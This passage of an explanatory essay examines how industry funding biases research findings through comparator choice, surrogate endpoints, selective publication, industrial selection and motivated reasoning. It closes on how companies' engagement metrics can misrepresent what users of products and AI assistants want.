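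Sometimes a sponsor doesn't need its product to win. A finding of no difference can be just as useful, and a sponsor can make one more likely by choosing a comparator that resembles the product. López-Moreno, Fresán, Marchena-Giráldez and colleagues (2025), in *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest*, reviewed 44 trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. Two thirds of the trials had links to the meat industry. The results were as follows:

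| | Favourable to meat | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-linked trials (29) | 6 (21%) | 23 (79%) | 0 |
| Independent trials (15) | 0 | 4 (27%) | 11 (73%) |

The results depended heavily on what the trials compared red meat with. When the alternative was another animal protein, such as chicken or fish, 16 of 23 trials found a neutral effect. When it was plant protein, 7 of 10 found that red meat did worse. The claim that beef is no worse for your cholesterol than chicken may be true, but it is little help to a reader deciding whether to eat more beans. *Effect of red meat consumption on cardiovascular risk factors*, a later analysis of 36 trials by López-Moreno, López-Gil and colleagues, found that plant protein lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 0.19 mmol per litre more than red meat did, though the team rated the certainty of all their evidence as low or very low.

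The review gives an odds ratio of 3.75 for a favourable or neutral result in industry-linked trials. That number matches the risk ratio (100 per cent divided by 26.7 per cent), so the review's description of such results as "nearly 4 times more likely" is right. How much of the gap between industry-linked and independent trials comes from the comparator is less clear, because the figures for animal and plant protein combine both kinds of trial, and the industry may also have funded trials that differed in other ways.

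Critics of the review argued instead that researchers who favour plant-based diets get results that suit them. Nestle (2025), in *Industry-funding analysis of the week*, agrees that ideology affects results but replies, much as Bero and Grundy do, that only financial ties consistently favour one side. That is a good reply for a large literature with many kinds of investigator, but it is less reassuring about 15 independent trials, whose investigators could happen to share a belief.

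Drug companies can also make a finding of no difference more likely by defining "no difference" generously. In a non-inferiority trial, the investigators try to show that a drug is not much worse than its competitor, and they decide in advance how much worse is acceptable. Heres and colleagues found trials in which a drug with only a little over 60 per cent of its competitor's effect would have counted as not much worse.

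### The outcome measure

Patients usually want to know whether a treatment will help them live longer or feel better. Those outcomes can take years to appear, so many trials instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test result or a scan. Surrogates are quicker and cheaper to measure, but a drug can improve one without helping the patient.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, examined 509 trials from three leading medical journals. For each trial they calculated the odds of a good outcome for patients on the new treatment relative to patients in the control group. Averaged over the trials with only commercial funding, this odds ratio was 1.92. For trials with only non-profit funding it was 1.32. In drug trials, most of the gap lay in the surrogates:

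| Drug trials | Commercial funding | Non-profit funding |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical endpoint, such as death or stroke | 1.55 (86 trials) | 1.29 (82 trials) |
| Surrogate endpoint | 4.10 (31 trials) | 1.66 (11 trials) |

The researchers report no significant difference for clinical endpoints, but the two confidence intervals barely touch (1.43 to 1.67 and 1.18 to 1.43), so there may be a modest difference there too.

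They also report that surrogates were about equally common in commercial trials (26 per cent) and non-profit ones (20 per cent). But those figures cover every kind of treatment, including surgery and behavioural programmes. For drug trials alone, their counts work out to 26 per cent of commercial trials and 12 per cent of non-profit ones. So companies may use surrogates more often, as well as getting larger effects when they do.

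This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the trials tested different drugs for different diseases and only 11 non-profit drug trials used a surrogate. Companies may have picked measures on which their drugs would do well, or their drugs may have had strong effects on something a laboratory can measure, as many good drugs do.

### Publication

A sponsor that pays for several studies may be able to choose which are made public. Oostrom provides the best measurement of this, finding that unfavourable results lowered a trial's chance of publication mainly when the drug's maker was involved.

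Industry records sometimes show how sponsors keep unfavourable results unpublished. After paying for the 1965 review, the Sugar Research Foundation funded a study of rats at the University of Birmingham, called Project 259, from 1967 to 1971. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* reconstructs the project from the industry's documents. The results suggested to the foundation that gut bacteria help to raise blood fats on a high-sugar diet, and that eating sugar might be associated with higher levels of an enzyme that earlier work had linked to bladder cancer in humans. The foundation ended the project and published nothing. Other scientists therefore lost the chance to follow up the results, although one study of rats would not have settled anything about human diets.

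Results can also be partly withheld. Heres and colleagues describe trial reports that gave results favouring the sponsor's drug in detail but put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end or left them out. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises work by Vedula and colleagues, who used internal company documents on the drug gabapentin and found discrepancies between the trial plans and the published reports.

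Publishing a good result several times can favour a sponsor, as withholding a bad one can. Heres and colleagues found trials that researchers had presented on several conference posters with different first authors, and later papers that reused a trial's data without mentioning the original report. Someone who counts publications could mistake one favourable trial for three.

These decisions have more effect where one company pays for most of the research. *Negative pressure wound therapy* reports that a single manufacturer sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials of this treatment, which uses suction to help wounds heal. The reviewers thought the available data too limited to say whether sponsorship had affected the evidence.

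### The interpretation

Authors have a lot of freedom when they write the conclusion. Two people can agree that a drug helps a little and causes some nausea but disagree about whether doctors should prescribe it.

Sponsors seem to benefit from this freedom. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* found that company-funded authors were more likely to recommend a drug, even after accounting for its benefits and side effects. Across the study's 370 trials, authors recommended the experimental drug in 16 per cent of trials with non-profit funding, 30 per cent of those that didn't report their funding, 35 per cent of those with mixed funding and 51 per cent of those with only commercial funding.

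The researchers also adjusted for the trial's quality, sample size and type of control treatment. They conclude that biased interpretation may be the reason, perhaps because authors' hopes influence how they read a doubtful result, even when they are sincere. There could be other reasons. For example, an academic running a publicly funded trial may hesitate to recommend a new drug because of its price, and so draw a more cautious conclusion from the same data.

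### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also shift a whole field without changing any scientist's decisions, by funding honest researchers whose methods already tend to favour it. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

One example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Many people who had heart attacks had an irregular heartbeat first, and doctors came to believe that suppressing it with a drug would prevent the attack. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could themselves threaten survival and that the vast majority of patients with irregular heartbeats needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died.

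Other cardiologists, including Morganroth and Winkle, were more enthusiastic about these drugs. Both judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats. A study can show this in days or weeks, whereas a study of survival takes years and costs far more.

Morganroth and Winkle judged heart drugs by a surrogate endpoint, the suppression of irregular beats. Drug companies looking for academic partners approached them. The companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate these drugs, where one speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure cardiac deaths. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. After Winkle identified a potentially deadly side effect and began to investigate the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published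 prolifically and gained influence. Through the early 1980s, suppression of irregular beats became the default measure, even among researchers with no industry money.

Then a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, tested the belief directly and reported in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

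Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth advocated the same methods before and after he began working with industry. Several industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. On this account nobody had to be corrupt, because companies only had to find researchers whose methods suited them and help those researchers do more work. The history can't show that funding was decisive, though, because a measure that gives an answer in weeks might have become popular without industry's help.

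Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money cannot influence anyone's judgement. In it, 20 researchers choose between a drug, with a success rate of 0.45, and no treatment, with a success rate of 0.50. In each round, each researcher tests the option they currently believe is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

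The researchers differ in method. Each one's apparent success rate with the drug comes from a normal distribution centred on the true rate:

*p*ᵢ ~ N(0.45, σ²)

The variance σ² measures how much methods differ across the field. A researcher with a high *p*ᵢ might count a calmer heartbeat as a success, while one with a low *p*ᵢ counts only survival. The company funds researcher *i* if *p*ᵢ exceeds 0.45 + *T*, where *T* is a small threshold such as 0.03. Funding lets the researcher run more trials per round and changes nothing else.

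Those additional trials show colleagues more results from the funded researcher, which moves their beliefs towards the drug. They also affect which methods newcomers learn. When someone leaves the field, their replacement learns a method from an existing researcher. The probability of learning from a given researcher is proportional to the number of trials that person runs, so funded researchers train more of the next generation.

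In the simulations, industry funding made the field less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not select researchers by method. Even without a sponsor, a field with varied methods could settle on the drug, which was the worse option.

Public funding did not necessarily help when Holman and Bruner added it to their model. Their public agency funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. Researchers start with between 50 and 100 trials, spread evenly, so about half qualify without industry money. An industry grant adds 20 trials, enough for about nine in ten of its recipients to qualify. The agency is meant only to reward productive scientists, but it ends up giving extra money to those the company had already picked. When the agency ignored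 industry-funded trials in judging productivity, its money made the field considerably more accurate.

The simulation shows that industrial selection can happen among honest people, but not how often it does. The simulated researchers accept one another's results without question and never realise that a colleague's method favours the drug, whereas real scientists argue about methods, as Lown's group did. There is also little research on how scientists come to seek or accept industry money, according to *The 'snowball effect'*, so it is hard to know how many sponsored researchers already held views that suited their sponsor.

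### An example with two kinds of laboratory

A simpler calculation shows how quickly selection can work. Suppose a sponsor pays for 100 studies in each round, half at laboratories whose method gives a favourable result 70 per cent of the time and half at laboratories whose method gives one 30 per cent of the time. The sponsor can expect 35 favourable results from the first group and 15 from the second, for a total of 50.

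For the next round, the sponsor hands out its 100 studies in proportion to the favourable results each group produced. The laboratories with the 70 per cent method now get 70 studies and the others get 30. The expected number of favourable results is 49 plus 9, or 58. If the sponsor keeps going, the numbers look like this:

| Round | Studies using the 70% method | Studies using the 30% method | Favourable results |
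|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 58 |
| 3 | 84 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 93 | 7 | 67 |

The share of favourable findings keeps rising towards 70 per cent, although no laboratory changes its method. The sponsor doesn't need to know that the methods differ, and may believe it is renewing the grants of its most successful partners.

If an independent funder kept the original even split, half of its studies would be favourable. By the third round, the sponsor's studies would be favourable 1.28 times as often, very close to the ratio of 1.27 that Cochrane's reviewers found for drug and device studies. The match is a coincidence because the example's numbers are invented, but the example shows that two rounds of fairly mild selection could produce a funding effect of that size without any bad or unpublished trials.

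### What one paper can reveal

An expert who reads a single paper closely can catch some of this. Trial reports usually state the doses, so the reader can compare them with treatment guidelines, as Heres and colleagues did. The reader can also see whether the investigators measured survival or only a blood test result, and whether the conclusion goes further than the results. But the reader needs an earlier record of the investigators' plans to find out whether they switched to a more favourable measure halfway through.

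Other problems don't appear in any one paper. A study of asbestos and lung cancer has no flaw for a reviewer to find, and seeing a pattern requires knowing what else the sponsor paid for. Unpublished trials show up only in registries, regulators' files and company records. Detecting industrial selection would require knowing whom the sponsor funded, whom it dropped and what methods those researchers used beforehand. Winkle's cancelled contracts, for example, would not appear in Morganroth's papers. Bero and Grundy write that financial conflicts may influence results through the framing of the question or incomplete reporting, even if a study's methods meet high standards.

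A reader can spot some misleading comparators in a single report, such as an excessive dose of risperidone, but others become apparent only across several trials. A trial of beef against chicken is reasonable on its own, and becomes misleading only if the industry funds many such trials and hardly any of beef against beans. The contradictions among the schizophrenia drugs likewise emerged only when Heres and colleagues compared the companies' trials.

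Outsiders rarely have the records for this kind of comparison. Tobacco is the main exception, because lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of internal documents that now total more than 70 million pages. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, a paper on an industry-funded study of second-hand smoke, credits those documents with what researchers know about how the industry's influence worked.

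## Motivated reasoning in researchers and organisations

When a sponsored study wrongly favours its sponsor and chance isn't to blame, someone may have lied about the result, the researchers may have talked themselves into it, or the sponsor may have picked honest researchers whose methods were likely to produce it. The published paper can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ, and a remedy for lying may do nothing about self-persuasion.

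### Deception, motivated reasoning and selection

The best evidence of deception is a gap between what researchers said privately and what they published, so it tends to come from internal documents and witnesses. Some scientists also admit to it in surveys. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2002 survey of 3,247 National Institutes of Health scientists, 15.5 per cent of whom admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. That figure combines falsified results with design changes, some of which may have been harmless. Inspections, penalties and protection for whistle-blowers make sense against deception, because people who are lying know what they need to stop doing.

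Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning that is biased towards a conclusion the person wants. Internal documents are unlikely to expose it, since the researchers believe what they published. One can instead look at how people act when a false belief would cost them money. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites Cheng and colleagues' study of the American housing bubble. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. The managers are unlikely to have done this if they knew that the market was about to collapse. Penalties are a poor remedy for motivated reasoning, because someone who thinks a report is accurate sees nothing to correct. It makes more sense to give the judgement to someone with no stake in the conclusion, or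 to have researchers commit to their measures and analysis before they see any results.

Under industrial selection, sponsors fund researchers whose work already favours them, so nobody's judgement has to change. The evidence for it is a researcher's record before the funding, such as Morganroth's in the case of the heart drugs. If researchers' findings shift when they take the money, selection can't be the whole explanation. Warning researchers selected this way about bias would achieve little, because the problem is who gets funded. Someone other than the sponsor has to choose the researchers, or fund enough others to balance them.

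### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that wanting a particular conclusion affects how people search their memories and weigh evidence. They tend to use the methods most likely to yield that conclusion, rather than the methods they would think most appropriate if they wanted to be accurate. But they still have to construct a justification that seems reasonable, and if they can't, they give the conclusion up. This suggests that motivated reasoning does the most damage where the evidence leaves room for judgement. A drug's maker can't easily explain away the deaths of half the patients who take it, but it can more easily justify a favourable conclusion from a trial with six plausible measures of success.

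The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated one form of motivated reasoning with a fake medical test, which Decision Science News describes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They told people the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. They told some people that a change meant they were ill, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip never changed, and people for whom this was bad news waited longer before they accepted the result.

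Checking unfavourable results more carefully than favourable ones can bias a company's overall findings, even if every correction is right. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments, of which 50 come out in its favour and 50 against, and in 10 of each 50 a programming error has reversed the result. The staff are pleased with the favourable results and accept them, but they check the unfavourable ones line by line and correct the 10 errors. The tally is now 60 to 40 in the company's favour, although checking all 100 would have left it at 50 to 50. An auditor who reviewed only the corrections would find nothing wrong.

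### Experiments on people who take a side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested whether having a side changes how people read evidence. Pairs of participants played the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same case file, guessed what a judge would award, said what settlement would be fair, and then tried to negotiate one. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and the others afterwards.

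Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the case file and others learned afterwards, but all of them knew by the time they bargained and had the same reasons to argue for their side. Plaintiffs gave higher figures than defendants, and the gap was wider among those who knew their side before reading. About 28 per cent of the pairs in that group failed to settle, against 6 per cent of the pairs who read the file first. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from this and related studies that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

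The true effect may be smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing their side first again made participants less likely to settle, but by much less than in the original, and the Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the entire drop in settlements, which fits the original explanation. The direction of the effect seems to have some support, but its size is in doubt.

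Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people could put such a bias aside when paid to be accurate. They put 112 participants into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price. The experimenters then asked each agent for a valuation that was as impartial as possible, which the clients never saw. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the estimate of a panel of eight professors of accounting and finance.

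The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents realised that their role had influenced them, but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. Moore and colleagues then ran a similar experiment in which every agent received the same flat fee, and the averages were $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. In that experiment, 57 per cent of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25 per cent of all the agents were.

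In the earlier of these two experiments, some agents were paid a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for further work from the client. Private bias did not differ significantly between the three pay groups. Moore and colleagues infer that working for someone with a known preference influenced the agents more than the money did. However, the experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of side and pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

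It is also unclear whether the agents' wishes biased their private valuations, since an agent on a fixed fee had nothing to gain from bias. Moore and colleagues suggest that once people have argued for a position, the arguments for it come to mind more easily, which could happen even to someone who didn't care about the outcome. If so, taking away a researcher's shares or bonus may not be enough to prevent bias, because someone who has spent a year making the case for a product may still find it hard to judge.

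Professional training may not protect people either. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five borderline cases. Auditors who imagined that the company in each case had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and those who imagined working for an outside investor approved them 21 per cent of the time. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the employer was imaginary and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which must have put many of them on their guard. In an earlier article, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) discuss why professionals often fail to notice such influence and call the process "moral seduction".

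### The objection from prior beliefs

People may examine unwelcome findings more closely for a perfectly good reason. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that people scrutinise information more when it conflicts with what they already believe, and this can be rational. Suppose a company's scientist is 90 per cent sure that a drug works. A trial of a kind that gives the wrong answer one time in five then finds that it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, the scientist's new probability should be

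P(works | negative trial) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

So the scientist should still think the drug probably works and the trial probably went wrong, and it makes sense to look for the mistake. An outsider who began at 50 per cent should drop to 20 per cent. The two now disagree about the same trial, although neither is guilty of wishful thinking. Company scientists may well start out more confident than outsiders, because they have seen the early data and because people who doubt a product are less likely to go and work on it.

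This makes everyday examples hard to interpret. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* describes how scientists accept results that confirm a hypothesis more or less at face value, but recode variables and look for flaws when a result contradicts it. The article calls it debatable whether this is rational. The same doubt applies to the saliva test. Most people expect to be healthy, so a sign of illness is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it could be reasonable to give the strip a little longer.

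Experimenters can avoid the objection by assigning people their stakes at random. Someone assigned to play the plaintiff has no more prior reason to believe plaintiffs than someone assigned to play the defendant, so if their judgements differ, the role must be responsible. Bénabou cites one such experiment, in which Mayraz assigned people to buy or sell at a future price and paid them to predict that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high or low price.

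Another approach is to measure people's initial beliefs and then test whether they update them as Bayes's rule requires. In an experiment by Eil and Rao that Bénabou describes, people received several rounds of objective information about their rank in IQ or physical attractiveness. They updated roughly as they should after good news but too little after bad news. Möbius and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for IQ, which disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank didn't reflect on the person. Prior beliefs can't explain this pattern because the Bayesian benchmark already accounts for them.

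### Investigators with financial ties

Nobody assigns drug researchers to companies at random, so the evidence about them is weaker. Ahn and colleagues took a random sample of drug trials published in 2013 and looked for personal ties between the drug's manufacturer and each trial's first and last authors. They counted consulting and speaking fees, travel, shares, patents and employment. The results for the 195 trials come to this:

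| | Positive result | Negative result | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator with a tie (132 trials) | 103 | 29 | 78% |
| No tie found (63 trials) | 33 | 30 | 52% |

After adjustment for industry funding of the trial, the odds ratio for a positive result was 3.57 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). It barely changed after further adjustment for sample size, comparator, type of outcome measure and several other features. The unadjusted risk ratio was about 1.5.

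Personal payments are hard to separate from trial funding because the two usually go together. Investigators had ties in 84 per cent of the industry-funded trials and 31 per cent of the others. *The ties that bind* (Lundh and Bero, 2017) gives this overlap as one reason why earlier studies of investigators' ties had conflicting results. The most informative comparison would be among trials that industry did not fund. For those trials, Ahn and colleagues could use only the ties that investigators had reported themselves. The odds ratio was 2.53, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 15, so the true association could be very strong or even in the opposite direction. Lundh was also surprised that industry funding was not associated with favourable results once the analysis included ties, according to *Investigators Financial Ties Come Under Close Scrutiny* in Applied Clinical Trials.

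Even a firm association between financial ties and favourable results could come from deception, motivated reasoning or selection. Investigators with ties might knowingly shade the results or interpret doubtful data too favourably. Companies might also seek out experts who already think well of the drug, and the unfavourable trials those experts run might go unpublished. The ties may not even have come before the results. Ahn and colleagues looked for ties in the two years before each trial was published, and by the end of that period the company would often have known the result. It might have hired some investigators as speakers because their trials went well.

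*Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* reports that, in trials of the diabetes drugs pioglitazone and rosiglitazone, favourable results were associated with the corresponding author's ties to the sponsor, and results were less favourable when the sponsor was a competitor. As in Oostrom's comparisons, the quality of the drug can't be the whole explanation. But the competitor's choice of dose or investigator could be, so this doesn't show that motivated reasoning was responsible.

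### Shared denial

A company's conclusions pass through many people, and one might expect colleagues to correct one another's wishful thinking. Bénabou built a model to show when they would do the reverse. In it, each member of a group decides whether to work on a joint project, and member *i* eventually receives

*U*ᵢ = θ[α*e*ᵢ + (1 − α)*e*₋ᵢ]

Here *e*ᵢ is 1 if the member works on the project and 0 otherwise, *e*₋ᵢ is the average for the other members, and θ is what the project is worth. A low α means that a member's payoff depends mostly on what colleagues do. Everyone sees the same news, which is either good (θ = θ_H) or bad (θ = θ_L). A member who gets bad news can accept it or deny it. Denial lets the member keep looking forward to success, and a parameter *s* measures how much that feeling is worth. The drawback is that the member keeps working on a project that isn't worth the effort.

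Suppose the project is worth 10 after good news and −5 after bad, good news has a 90 per cent chance, α is 0.25, working reduces a member's payoff by 1 and *s* is 0.2. Suppose also that future payoffs count fully and self-deception takes no effort. When the news is bad, a member who denies it loses 2.5 through wasted work and damage. If the colleagues accept the news and stop working, the hopeful feeling is worth only 2.25, so the member does better to accept it too. If they carry on, the feeling is worth 2.7 and denial is the better choice. The truth is more painful in this case because most of the member's payoff depends on colleagues who are making things worse.

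The same group could therefore face the facts or deny them, depending on what its members expect of one another. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. With *q* as the probability of good news, both outcomes are possible for some values of *s* whenever

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The right-hand side is the harm that a member suffers from colleagues' delusions. In the example it is 3.75, against 1.5 on the left. If the project is still worth something after bad news (θ_L is positive), denial isn't contagious, because colleagues who press on do some good, which makes the bad news easier to accept.

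Managers usually affect their subordinates' prospects more than the other way round, so the model predicts that subordinates will adopt their managers' beliefs. The model also gives companies a reason to protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because once it does, everyone may prefer to ignore whoever brings it.

Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated reasoning at the level of a whole firm or market. He relied on investigations of disasters such as NASA's shuttle accidents and the collapse of Enron. Enron's employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, although they could have moved the money out at nearly any point. That looks more like sincere belief than deception, though some employees may not have thought about their pensions. People investigated these disasters because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate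 how common shared denial is.

### How honest reports can mislead senior staff

A company can also reach a biased conclusion when nobody is in denial. Suppose ten analysts each run an honest test of a different product change, and none of the changes affects user satisfaction. The estimates vary by chance, with a standard error of one percentage point. The head of research has time to show executives only three results and picks the largest gains because they seem most worth acting on. On average, those three will show a gain of about 1.1 points, so the executives see three sound studies that all suggest an improvement.

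Targets can have a similar effect on a single team. A team that has to show an improvement by the end of the quarter has good reason to keep trying measures until one shows it, and little reason to look further after that. If it has five independent measures, each with a 10 per cent chance of reaching the target by luck, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will. The team may then sincerely believe that this measure best captures what users care about.

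Promotion works more slowly, in much the same way as industrial selection. If a company promotes analysts whose tests lead to launches that look successful, those whose methods tend to find improvements will rise. They will then train the newcomers and decide which results go to the executives.

Neither penalties for false reporting nor removing the analysts' bonuses would help in any of these cases. The executives who saw three gains could discover the problem by asking for all ten results, which would average about zero.

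## How companies infer what users want and where their interests enter

Even with all ten results, the executives would depend on what the analysts had chosen to measure. To infer what users want, a company's staff pick a signal, decide what to compare and whom to count, interpret the difference, and decide whether to give the result more weight than what users say. Each of these choices can favour the company, much as the choice of comparator can favour the sponsor of a drug trial.

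### Choosing a signal

An engagement signal is a record of use, such as clicks, messages sent or time spent, that a company treats as evidence of what users want. These signals are inexpensive to collect, arrive immediately and cover every user. They also tend to rise and fall with revenue, so a team that uses one to measure satisfaction has usually picked a measure that suits the company.

People may use a product more because it has got worse. A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing once gave some users very poor results, and Kohavi and colleagues (2012) report that these users made over 10 per cent more distinct queries, presumably because their first searches had failed. Revenue per user rose by over 30 per cent, according to a passage that Greg Linden (2012) quotes on his blog. Linden explains that people were clicking on adverts instead of the search results. If Microsoft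 had taken either increase as a sign of satisfaction, it would have wrongly concluded that users preferred the poor results.

Some companies choose better signals. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a textbook on online experiments, notes that Bing weighs revenue against measures of users' experience, including the number of sessions per user. The session count is still an engagement signal, but it is harder to raise by making the product worse, because people who can't find what they need will probably come back less often.

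Ratings seem closer to what users want, but a developer that collects them only right after a response won't learn whether the advice later turned out badly. According to the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), success for today's assistants is whatever the user endorses at the end of a turn. The paper proposes also measuring later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals.

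A company can also ask an AI model to predict what users will like. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) checks such predictions against 1.17 million answers from three platforms. AI models asked to write more engaging answers added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Real engagement was more strongly associated with emotional and expressive writing, and had a slight negative association with explicit reasoning. This doesn't show that the emotional answers were better for readers. But a company that uses a model in place of its users should expect consistent errors about what they like.

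### What to compare and whom to count

An A/B test shows only how one version does against another, and the company picks both. A test of closing questions in an assistant's answers might compare them with abrupt endings or with a single brief suggestion. The questions could easily win against the abrupt endings but lose against the suggestion.

The company also decides how long the test lasts. Linden recalls that pop-up adverts won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the adverts were hurting customers' long-term happiness and the company's revenue. Amazon had a commercial reason to act on that finding. If a feature makes people unhappy but never costs the company money, it may be nobody's job to run the longer test.

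Whom to count is a less obvious choice. Suppose a company gives each version of an assistant to 1,000 people and looks at their use after a month:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People still using it | 900 | 700 |
| Daily messages per remaining user | 10 | 12 |
| Daily messages per person assigned | 9 | 8.4 |

Messages are up 20 per cent among the people who stayed but down 7 per cent among everyone who was assigned a version. The new version may not have made anyone more active. If it only drove away 200 people who each sent three messages a day, the average for the remaining 700 would be exactly 12.

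*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a chatbot in live use, defines "engagement depth" as engagement during a one-week test among users who engaged at all. This measure is reasonable alongside a count of how many users engaged, but misleading on its own.

Each launch also changes who is left for the next test. If people who dislike long chats leave this year, next year's test will show that users like long chats, which will be true of those who remain. This resembles industrial selection, except that the product affects which users stay, and the company doesn't have to select researchers.

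### How longer use can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give an example of why it is hard to infer what people want from what they do. A guest at a party eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host could refill the bowl, concluding that the guest loves chips, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model of an online platform user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item, such as a video or a post, appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the person goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. Time on the platform also means giving up whatever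 else the person could be doing, which has value *W*.

A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of it. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W*. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*. The expected number of items *T* and the expected net benefit *S* are then

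E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure would be negative, the person stays away altogether. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, some cases look like this:

| | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
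| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As hard as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

In two of these cases, sessions last ten items, but the user gains twice as much as at the start in one and nothing in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it can change only how hard the content is to put down, which the paper calls "moreishness", then maximising session length leaves the user with no net benefit. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit abruptly, after a long rise in session length.

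Gripping content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose that *v* rises from 2 towards 2.8 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The net benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9. Session length rises throughout. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's interests only until *p* reaches 0.5, and session lengths alone don't show where that point is.

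The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so the mistake doesn't require a profit motive. A company that earns more from longer sessions can make the same mistake and has less reason to check for it.

The model relies on two debatable assumptions. The first is that the preferences people have on reflection are their real ones. This is a stipulation, because people can also look back too harshly on an evening they enjoyed. The second is that users can judge whether a visit will be worth it on average. If they overestimate the value of visiting, they could keep coming back and end up worse off than if they had never visited.

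### Clicks, answers and flattery

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what users engage with to what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm predicted which tweets people would engage with, for example by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. Participants then went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

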